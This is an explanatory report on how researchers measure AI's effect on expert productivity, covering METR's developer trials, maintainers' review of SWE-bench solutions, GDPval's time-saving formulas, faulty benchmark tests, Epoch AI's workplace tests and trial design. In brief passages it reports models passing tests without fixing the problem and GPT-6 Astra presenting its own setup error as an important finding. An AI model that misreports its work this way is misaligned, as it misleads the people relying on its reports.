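Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules, and an agent's work might be acceptable more often elsewhere. Human review does not always lead to rejection. On one issue in METR's own code, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet received full marks from maintainers in all five runs, which Kwa and colleagues reserved for work that could be merged as it stood. This was an easy case, since a maintainer fixed the issue in five minutes and the same model scored zero on most of the other issues.

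METR also tested only one model in one basic setup. Project-specific instructions, with examples of good documentation and tests, might have fixed some of the problems, as might a second attempt after feedback, which human developers usually get. METR did not treat the results as an upper limit on what AI could do. The agent had made partial progress on tests and documentation. The researchers thought these skills might be improving about as fast as its ability to write working code, though from a lower level. They expected future progress to depend partly on whether AI models can judge code quality well enough to help train other models. They thought it somewhat unlikely that AI agents would eventually need less documentation and tidiness than people do, since both help any project as it grows.

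## Can a success rate be turned into time saved?

Researchers can turn a success rate into an estimate of time saved if they also know how long people spend instructing the AI, checking its work and dealing with failures. The estimate depends on what counts as a success and on what people do with failed work. On the 18 tasks from METR's trial, the same agent could save time or waste it, depending on which of METR's figures researchers use. In a similar calculation for office work in 2025, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 would make experts 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone finished the tasks 90 times as fast as the experts did.

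### Discarding or repairing failed work

Suppose a person gives every task to an AI before trying it by hand. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *H* is the average time a task takes by hand.
- *S* is set-up time, which covers writing instructions and any waiting that the person can't use for other work.
- *R* is the time the person spends reviewing the AI's work.
- *p* is the AI's success rate.
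- *C* is the average time the person needs to correct the AI's work.

If the person throws failed work away and starts again by hand, the expected time is

time with AI = S + R + (1 − p) · H

Every task takes set-up time, *S*, and review time, *R*, and the share that fails, 1 − *p*, also needs the full time by hand, *H*. AI saves time if the average total per task is less than *H*, so *S* + *R* must be less than *p* · *H*.

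If the person repairs the AI's work instead, the expected time is

time with AI = S + R + C

Now AI saves time if S + R is less than H − C. The success rate does not appear in this condition because C is an average over all the AI's work, including any that needs no repair. In practice, a person might repair some solutions and discard others. This would be faster than following either rule every time if the person could tell which option was quicker.

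### The calculation with METR's figures

The inputs from METR's 18 tasks are 78 minutes to do the work by hand, a 38% pass rate, no mergeable solutions and an estimated 42 minutes of repair. METR did not measure set-up and review time for these runs, so the last two columns use an assumed total of 20 minutes.

| Figure used | Set-up and review time at which AI stops saving time | Total time with AI | Speed ratio |
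|---|---|---|---|
| 38% pass the tests; discard the rest | 30 minutes | 68 minutes | 1.14 |
| 0% are mergeable; discard everything | 0 minutes | 98 minutes | 0.80 |
| Repair everything in 42 minutes | 36 minutes | 62 minutes | 1.26 |

The test score and the repair estimate both predict a speedup, while the merge score predicts a slowdown. With a merge score of zero, AI could not save time, however quick set-up and review were, because the person would still have to do every task by hand.

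A 19% slowdown like the one in METR's trial would turn 78 minutes into 93. To produce that result, set-up and review would have to take about 51 minutes if developers repaired everything, about 44 under the test score, and about 15 under the merge score. The trial can't show which of these figures is right, because developers mostly worked alongside the AI in small steps instead of handing over whole tasks.

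The test score overstates the time saved here because it doesn't include the estimated 26 minutes of repair that passing solutions still needed. Adding that time for 38% of tasks reduces the allowance for set-up and review from 30 minutes to about 20.

The inputs also come from slightly different sets of work. The 78 minutes and the 38% cover all 18 tasks, but the repair estimate covers only the 15 solutions that METR reviewed. METR reports a pass rate of 27% for those 15, which would lower the test-score allowance to 21 minutes. Chance has a larger effect, since the interval around the 38% pass rate is 19% to 57%, which gives an allowance of 15 to 44 minutes.

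Multiplying an average success rate by an average time can also mislead. Suppose two tasks take 30 and 126 minutes by hand, for an average of 78. If the AI succeeds only on the short one, its success rate is 50%, and the formula gives a saving of 39 minutes per task before set-up and review. The AI actually saves 30 minutes in total, or 15 per task. Agents usually do better on shorter tasks, so the formula tends to overstate the gain.

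### GDPval's test of office work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the discard formula to a much wider range of work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. In one example on the *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write an illustrated guide to handling reservations.

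The time estimates use a public set of 220 tasks. For each task, the researchers collected three outputs from each model, and three experts in the occupation compared each output with a human professional's work. The experts saw both without labels, although a model's style could identify it, and Grok sometimes named itself. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it won. Human judges can consider style and relevance as well as correctness, which avoids some of the limits of automated tests. But two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

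OpenAI's formula replaces the success rate with the win rate, *w*, and set-up time with *M*, the time the model takes to respond:

time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) · H

The experts who wrote the tasks reported an average time by hand of 404 minutes, and others in the same occupation checked the reported times. Software that timed the graders recorded an average review time of 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the speed ratio is 404 ÷ 360 = 1.12.

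OpenAI calculated costs the same way, using median wages for the experts' time. The average task cost $361 to do by hand and $86 to review.

| Model | Win rate | Speed: model alone | Speed: one attempt | Speed: repeated attempts | Cost: model alone | Cost: one attempt | Cost: repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
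| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A cost ratio above 1 means that using AI is cheaper. The "model alone" columns leave out quality and the expert's time. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) uses them to claim that models were roughly a hundred times faster than professionals. The "model alone" ratios fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 because the better models took longer to respond. The ratios that include review and redoing rise because better models leave less work to redo.

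The ratios are projections, because nobody timed the experts doing these tasks with AI. They also depend partly on how well people estimated their own working time. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours by hand for the same 220 tasks instead of 6.7, which would make GPT-5's ratio for one attempt about 1.24.

### Trying again after a failure

In the "repeated attempts" columns, the expert keeps asking the model for a new version until one is good enough. The published ratios match an unlimited number of attempts, for which the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w. For GPT-5, that is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes.

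One attempt saves time if the win rate is above (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% for these models. The same threshold applies to repeated attempts. GPT-4o's win rate is well below the threshold, so repeated attempts lose even more time, while o4-mini's is barely above it.

The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If a model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, retrying wastes time. Suppose GPT-5 could do 39% of the tasks every time and the rest never. An expert who made two attempts before giving up would average about 429 minutes per task, which is slower than working by hand. OpenAI's formula gives about 333 minutes for two attempts.

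The truth is probably somewhere between the two, since when METR ran a GPT-5 agent repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed on many tasks, but not on all. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that a real expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing, so their formula may underestimate the time AI saves in those respects.

### What counts as a failure

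The paper defines the win rate as the share of outputs that experts rated better than the human's. However, GPT-5's 39.0% win rate seems to include ties, because OpenAI later reported 38.8% for wins and ties together and 35.5% for clear wins. Using only clear wins would lower the speed ratio from 1.12 to 1.08.

A bigger problem is that an output can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often chose "acceptable but subpar." About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic," and in 23% the rater considered the model's work better. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5's ratio would rise to about 2.2. A client who expects work as good as an expert's would also reject the subpar work, so the gain depends on the standard the work has to meet.

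Work that isn't good enough may not need redoing from scratch. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts noted broken formatting in about 5% of GPT-5's outputs, missing required content in another 5%, and factual errors in 2%. Formatting might take minutes to fix, but the formula includes the full 404 minutes. If repairing a losing output took half as long as doing the task by hand, the ratio would be about 1.7.

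Counting set-up time would lower the estimate. GDPval gives the model complete instructions, and the formula leaves out the time spent writing them. GPT-5's estimated saving is only 44 minutes per task, so instructions that took that long to write would cancel it. Shorter instructions would not necessarily help. When OpenAI cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context.

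### Estimates for newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons and clearly won 49.8%. It also said that the model worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals at under 1% of the cost. The speed and cost figures again exclude reviewing and redoing the model's output.

If the time to do the task by hand and the time to review the output stayed the same, the original formula would give GPT-5.2 a speed ratio of about 1.5 for one attempt. Counting only clear wins would reduce it to about 1.2. The conference poster reports a slightly higher rate of wins and ties for the top model, roughly 74%, but the conference paper keeps the original speed and cost ratios.

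Raising the win rate further would save only limited time, because someone still has to review the work. If a model won every comparison and responded instantly, the expert would still spend 109 minutes per task on review, and the speed ratio would be 3.7. A higher ratio would require faster review or less of it.

In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar found that larger gains on GDPval went with faster growth in business use of the company's strongest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, such as engineering and sales. This correlation is fairly weak, and heavier use does not prove that people save time.

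### Unnoticed errors

Both formulas assume that reviewers notice every failure. A reviewer who misses one appears to save time, because there is nothing to redo until the problem comes to light. Let *m* be the share of failures that reviewers miss and *L* the average time that each missed failure costs later. The discard formula becomes

time with AI = S + R + (1 − p) · [(1 − m) · H + m · L]

If a missed failure takes longer to fix than doing the task by hand, careless review makes AI look faster at first but slows the work overall. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs, or nearly 2% of all its outputs, as catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If reviewers caught every other failure but missed these, AI would stop saving time once each one took about 47 hours to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues left such mistakes out of their estimates and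 acknowledged that they can be very expensive in some fields.

Both studies may also have made faults easier to find than they are in ordinary work, where a person who uses AI instead of doing a task themselves has no finished version to check against. METR's reviewers could compare the agent's solution with the original developer's, and GDPval's graders saw a professional's work beside the model's.

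### Review time and quality

OpenAI used the same 109-minute review time for every model, but review time probably depends on the quality of the work. An expert can quickly reject an output if the requested file is missing, as it often was with Gemini and Grok. If GPT-5's failures took 10 minutes to reject and its successes still took 109 minutes to check, its speed ratio would rise from 1.12 to about 1.35. Plausible work with a hidden fault could take longer to review than work that is plainly good or bad, which would lower the ratio.

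The 109 minutes may also be a poor estimate of how long ordinary review takes. Graders were comparing pieces of work, while a person using AI may have only one to read but must be sure enough of it to rely on it. Patwardhan and colleagues also did not count the time professionals spend checking their own or each other's work. Including that time would increase the estimate for work done without AI and make AI look better by comparison.

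### Choosing what to delegate

The formulas also assume that a person gives AI every task. Someone who knew in advance which tasks it would get right could delegate only those, and the expected time would be

time with AI = p · (S + R) + (1 − p) · H

With METR's test score and 20 minutes for set-up and review, this comes to 56 minutes instead of 68, and the speed ratio rises from 1.14 to 1.39. With the merge score, the person would not delegate any tasks and so would lose no time.

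Real people fall short of this, as the developers in METR's trial did when they kept using AI that slowed them down. GDPval's win rates are a rough guide to what to delegate. They were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell as tasks got longer, but a success would save the most time on long tasks.

### Waiting for the AI

Waiting hardly affects GPT-5's result, because the model took only 4.5 minutes per task. It matters more for GPT-5.2, which would take about 37 minutes per task if it worked 11 times as fast as a professional. If an expert could do other work while waiting, the speed ratio for one attempt would rise from about 1.5 to 1.8.

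Agents can take longer still. OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the new model needed roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some people fill the time by running several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people using OpenAI's Codex agent managed at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. But the agents' work still needs review, and at 109 minutes per review, a person could check only four pieces of work in an eight-hour day.

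## Would people accept work that passes a benchmark's tests?

In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers had reviewed solutions to tasks from their own projects. Later that year, Epoch AI gave leading models some of its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

METR (2025) reviewed only four passing solutions in its 18-task study. The 2026 study reviewed far more passing solutions, and its reviewers normally decide which code to merge into their projects.

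### How the maintainers reviewed the code

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The solutions came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample was about as hard as the full benchmark.

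The maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human solutions, which METR picked at random from the original fixes for these tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions came from people, but they might have guessed from the style or recognized an old change to their own project.

The reviews took place on GitHub, where the projects normally handle pull requests, but they differed from ordinary reviews in two ways. The projects' automatic checks did not work on old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the solutions had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore any missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write them, and this made the review more lenient than usual.

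The maintainer either accepted each solution or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the work had progressed toward being mergeable. Maintainers reviewed several models' solutions to the same task. METR checked whether this repetition made them harsher or more lenient and found no sign of either.

### Correcting for inconsistent judgments

Maintainers had merged all 47 human solutions in the past, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them this time. Most of the rejected ones must have come close, since the reviewers thought the human solutions were on average 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR took this as a sign that decisions about the last details are partly subjective, and it adjusted the models' results to allow for that:

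corrected merge rate = raw merge rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, the corrected rate is 50%, because 34% is half of what human work achieved.

Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good work that reviewers reject, but not for bad work that they accept. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of mergeable solutions and also 10% of unmergeable ones. A raw rate of 34% would then mean that (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or 41%, of the model's solutions were mergeable, rather than the 50% that dividing by 0.68 gives. METR's correction may therefore overstate how many of the models' solutions are mergeable.

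### The gap between tests and maintainers

METR counted any solution that failed the tests as a rejection. On average, the corrected merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap was 34.9 points without the correction. Together, the two gaps imply these approximate averages:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Solution passes the tests | 58% |
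| Maintainers would merge it, raw | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge it, corrected | 33% |

Among solutions that passed, maintainers accepted about 39%, or 58% after the correction.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 human solutions, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would give a gap of 16 to 30 points. Chance in the human sample is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

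METR also tried a looser standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard. The models' scores were still about half of their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain the whole gap.

The gap varied by project:

| Project | Average gap | Change in the gap per year |
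|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18 points | −12 points |
| Sphinx | 23 points | +21 points |
| pytest | 43 points | +24 points |

Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so a strict reviewer could affect the results in the same way as strict project standards.

Across all three projects, test scores rose faster than merge rates, widening the gap between them by 9.6 points a year. The evidence for this trend is weak, because its standard error of 5.5 gives a 95% interval from about −1 to +20 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the trend fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The gap itself changed much less, to 20.6 points.

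The difference is larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon:

| Model | Solutions that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

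A moderate drop in success can greatly shorten a horizon because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a drop from 50% to 26% cuts the horizon to less than a third of its length. These horizons are also rough estimates, because SWE-bench Verified covers such a narrow range of task lengths that METR had to extend the curves beyond the data.

### Why maintainers rejected passing solutions

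Some rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that did not match the project's. Others were for more serious faults, where the solution broke other code or did not fix the reported problem despite passing the tests.

Maintainers accepted many more solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without working properly. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Much of its progress was on tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests and Claude 4 Opus fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as Claude 4 Opus, but its code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

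A developer who repairs the AI's code probably finds working code in a poor style more useful than code that doesn't work. Both count as failures in a merge rate, so the rate can miss progress that saves people time. METR suggests a study that would avoid this problem by timing how long it takes to reach a finished solution with and without an agent.

### Would feedback or better instructions close the gap?

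The comparison favored people because each agent had only one attempt, while the human solutions were the final versions that maintainers had already accepted. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were unable to produce mergeable work.

METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. Instructions seem less likely to help when an agent has misunderstood the problem. A person can write standing instructions once but has to give feedback on every task, so a higher merge rate after several rounds of feedback might bring little or no gain in productivity.

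In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article about a forecasting survey and gave it two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared and many small errors remained. The researcher decided it would be better to rewrite the article from scratch. This is one person's judgment of one article, but it shows that a chance to revise does not always make the work usable.

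### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
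| Tests require particular details of the code that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three problems in one pull request. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

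OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% applies only to those tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Faults like these could account for part of METR's gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. Suppose 16% of the tasks in METR's sample were faulty, and every model wrote working code for them that failed the tests. If maintainers accepted this code as often as they accepted solutions that passed, the corrected merge rate would rise by 9 or 10 points, which would still leave a gap of about 15 points.

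The real effect is probably smaller. METR had maintainers look at 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Adjusting for this barely changed the results. The check is rough because METR had not chosen those solutions at random.

OpenAI also found a problem that inflates scores, which researchers call contamination. The benchmark's tasks and solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, all could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

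Contamination may not affect the gap METR found much. A model that remembers the original fix can write code that passes the tests and that maintainers are likely to accept, which raises both the pass rate and the acceptance rate. But both rates could then overstate how well models would do on new problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

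Some of these tests were too lax, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests could also explain why METR's maintainers found solutions that passed but did not fix the problem.

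### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI judged models as it would judge an employee instead of using automated tests, starting with the researcher's experiment in February 2026. Besides the article, the researcher asked AI tools to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model and to copy a finished article onto two websites. None of the work was good enough to use. The rebuilt website worked but had wrong predictions and missing features. On the copying task, one tool failed to transfer the text properly, and another transferred the text but invented the footnotes.

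In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger test that followed in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

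For each task, Epoch used a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. If a model's work met every item, Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. They write that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

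The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment but set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one for the same task.

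A score of 65% does not mean that AI could do 65% of the work or save 65% of the time. The items a model meets may be the easy ones, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores would imply. They predict a larger effect as models reach 100% on more tasks and people delegate those tasks to them. Some of the gain could come earlier if flawed work is quick to fix, but Epoch did not measure how long fixes take.

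Hong tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index fell short of Epoch's standard. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, using the models' results to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 the month before.

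The index can rank models, but it has no maximum, and no score on it marks the point where a model can do an employee's work. A model can therefore lead the index and still produce work that Epoch would send back. The rankings can also differ. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two were roughly tied on Epoch's tasks. Eleven tasks may have been too few to detect a difference between such similar models.

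Epoch's tasks also come from one small research group and may not represent office work in general. Human work might not always meet every rubric item either, just as METR's maintainers did not accept every human solution. The models' overall results also look worse because Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October set. It did so because Fable 5.1 could usually do the task acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

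## How should a trial of AI help for experts be designed?

In August 2025, METR began to repeat its developer trial with newer tools and more people. By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some withheld tasks where they expected AI to help most. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the results unreliable and listed other ways to run such a study. Most alternatives need more participants, use less realistic work or answer a narrower question.

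### What to randomize

METR randomized tasks in both trials, so differences in skill between developers mostly cancelled out. But this design requires people willing to do some of their work without AI, and what they learn on one task can affect the next.

Researchers can instead randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for all tasks or for none. This takes many more participants, and those in the group without AI may drop out or use it anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI help or were running one. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because patients in the control group usually can't get the drug, while anyone with internet access can use a chatbot. Suggested remedies included laptops that block AI sites and an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to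 using AI and researchers could drop their data.

Colleagues also share tips and code, which can spread the effect of AI to colleagues who don't have access to it. Randomizing whole teams reduces this problem, but teammates tend to do similar work, so each extra teammate adds less information.

A trial can also balance people and tasks together. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers reproduced results from published papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes by hand. The study balanced its random assignment across researchers and papers so that neither condition would get most of the fast workers or easy papers. Nobody received a paper they had seen while choosing papers for the study. However, the five researchers also wrote the study, so they may have had expectations about the result.

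### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose *n* people each do *k* tasks, and researchers analyze the logarithm of the times, as METR did. Write *w* for how much one person's times vary from task to task after adjusting for forecasts, and *b* for how much people differ in their usual speed. Both are standard deviations. If each person does half the tasks with AI, the standard error of the estimated effect is

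SE = √(4w² / (n · k))

If half the people use AI for every task and the other half for none, it is

SE = √(4(b² + w²/k) / n)

The *b* drops out of the first formula because a slow worker is slow both with AI and without it.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. A 20% cut in time is 0.223 on the logarithmic scale, so the standard error can be at most 0.08. The standard error in METR's first trial implies that *w* was about 0.6. If *b* is 0.5, a fairly slow developer takes 1.6 times as long as an average one, and the trial needs this many people:

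| What researchers randomize | 10 tasks per person | 40 tasks per person |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's tasks | 23 people | 6 people |
| People | about 180 people | about 165 people |

Extra tasks hardly help when researchers randomize people, because they do nothing to reduce the differences between people.

The calculation assumes that AI changes everyone's times by the same percentage. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial that compares each person's tasks with and without AI needs 29 people instead of 23, or 12 instead of 6. Using only a few developers is therefore risky, even if each does many tasks.

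*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI. With 10 tasks per person, this raises the required sample to 39 people if each person's tasks with AI are compared with their own tasks without it, and to about 305 if people with AI are compared with people without it. Testing whether AI helps one group more than another, such as novices more than experts, takes roughly four times the sample needed for the main effect.

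The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. In this example, that is plenty for comparing tasks done by the same person, but too few for comparing different people. Large trials are also slow. METR (2026) describes a biology trial with 153 novices that cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran.

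### Self-chosen or fixed tasks

A trial in which experts choose tasks from their own work can measure how AI affects people who already know the project. But participants then control which tasks the researchers see, and can leave out those that suit AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks prevents this, but participants usually don't know the code, and a small set of tasks may not represent their jobs.

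In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, and those with an AI assistant took 30.7% less time at the median. Borg and colleagues treat this figure as observational, so differences between the people in the two groups could explain part of it.

In a randomized trial at Google, 96 developers worked on the same C++ task. Developers with AI were 21% faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for skill and familiarity with the task. This fits the power calculation, since 96 people doing one task each is a small sample for detecting an effect of that size.

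### What to measure

Researchers can record active human time or elapsed time, which runs from the start of a task to its end. The choice matters most when people run several agents at once.

Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand. With agents, each takes 10 minutes to explain, 30 minutes to run and 15 minutes to review. The developer explains both tasks, waits for the first agent to finish, then reviews the two results in turn. The first task runs from minute 0 to minute 55 and the second from minute 10 to minute 70.

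| Measure | By hand | With agents | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed times of the two tasks, added together | 120 minutes | 115 minutes | 1.04 |
| Time until both tasks are done | 120 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.71 |
| Active human time | 120 minutes | 50 minutes | 2.40 |

Adding the elapsed times counts most of the period twice, so the gain nearly disappears. Active time measures the gain correctly only if the developer can use the 20 idle minutes for something else and loses nothing by switching. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests using activity logs to separate active from idle time, which would be more reliable than asking people to recall it.

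Comparing times is fair only if the finished work is equally good. One way to check is to have people grade it without knowing whether AI helped. Borg and colleagues used a more practical test in their second phase, where new developers working without AI extended randomly assigned code from the first phase. Code written with AI was not clearly quicker or slower to extend, and the results were not clearly better or worse. This suggests that the time saved in the first phase did not come from writing code that was harder for others to work with, at least on one small application.

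Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes. The 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity used a median of five measures each. Even "completion time" could mean measured minutes, an estimated percentage or a survey rating. The review concluded that most of these results can be compared only by whether work got faster or slower.

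Measures based on people's perceptions showed positive results more often than objective measures did (71% versus 55%). Part of the difference may come from survey wording, because a person who disagrees that AI improved their productivity might mean that it made no difference or that it slowed them down. The reviewers also warn that the test behind this comparison is only exploratory because some papers contributed several results.

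### Pay, training and the tools themselves

Experts are expensive. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work using law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. METR's first trial had 246 tasks, which at an average of two hours each and $150 an hour would come to about $74,000 in pay. With the same average task length, 800 tasks would cost $240,000 at that rate or $80,000 at $50 an hour.

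Higher pay can persuade people to work without AI, but rewards for good results can tempt the control group to cheat by using it. Low pay may change who takes part, since experts whose time is most valuable are the most likely to decline.

A trial without training estimates what people gain from AI at their present level of skill, while one with thorough training estimates what they could gain. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI might gain little from it at first but could do much better after six months of practice. Researchers can also measure experience beforehand and balance it between the groups. In Borg and colleagues' first phase, the estimated speedup for habitual AI users was 55.9%, but people who use AI often may differ from others in ways besides practice.

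The AI can change during a trial too. One interviewee's team noticed a model refusing more requests, although its name had stayed the same. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. Using a version that is guaranteed not to change avoids this, though the result may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

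### METR's second developer trial

Ten developers from the first trial returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The 57 developers had a median of 10 years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR assigned and timed the tasks as it had in the first trial.

With AI, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (−38% to +9%) and new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

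The shift from +19% in the first trial to −18% is harder to attribute to chance. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. However, the first figure covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who agreed to come back.

METR (2026) considers the missing developers and tasks the most serious problem. More developers than before refused to join or dropped out because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

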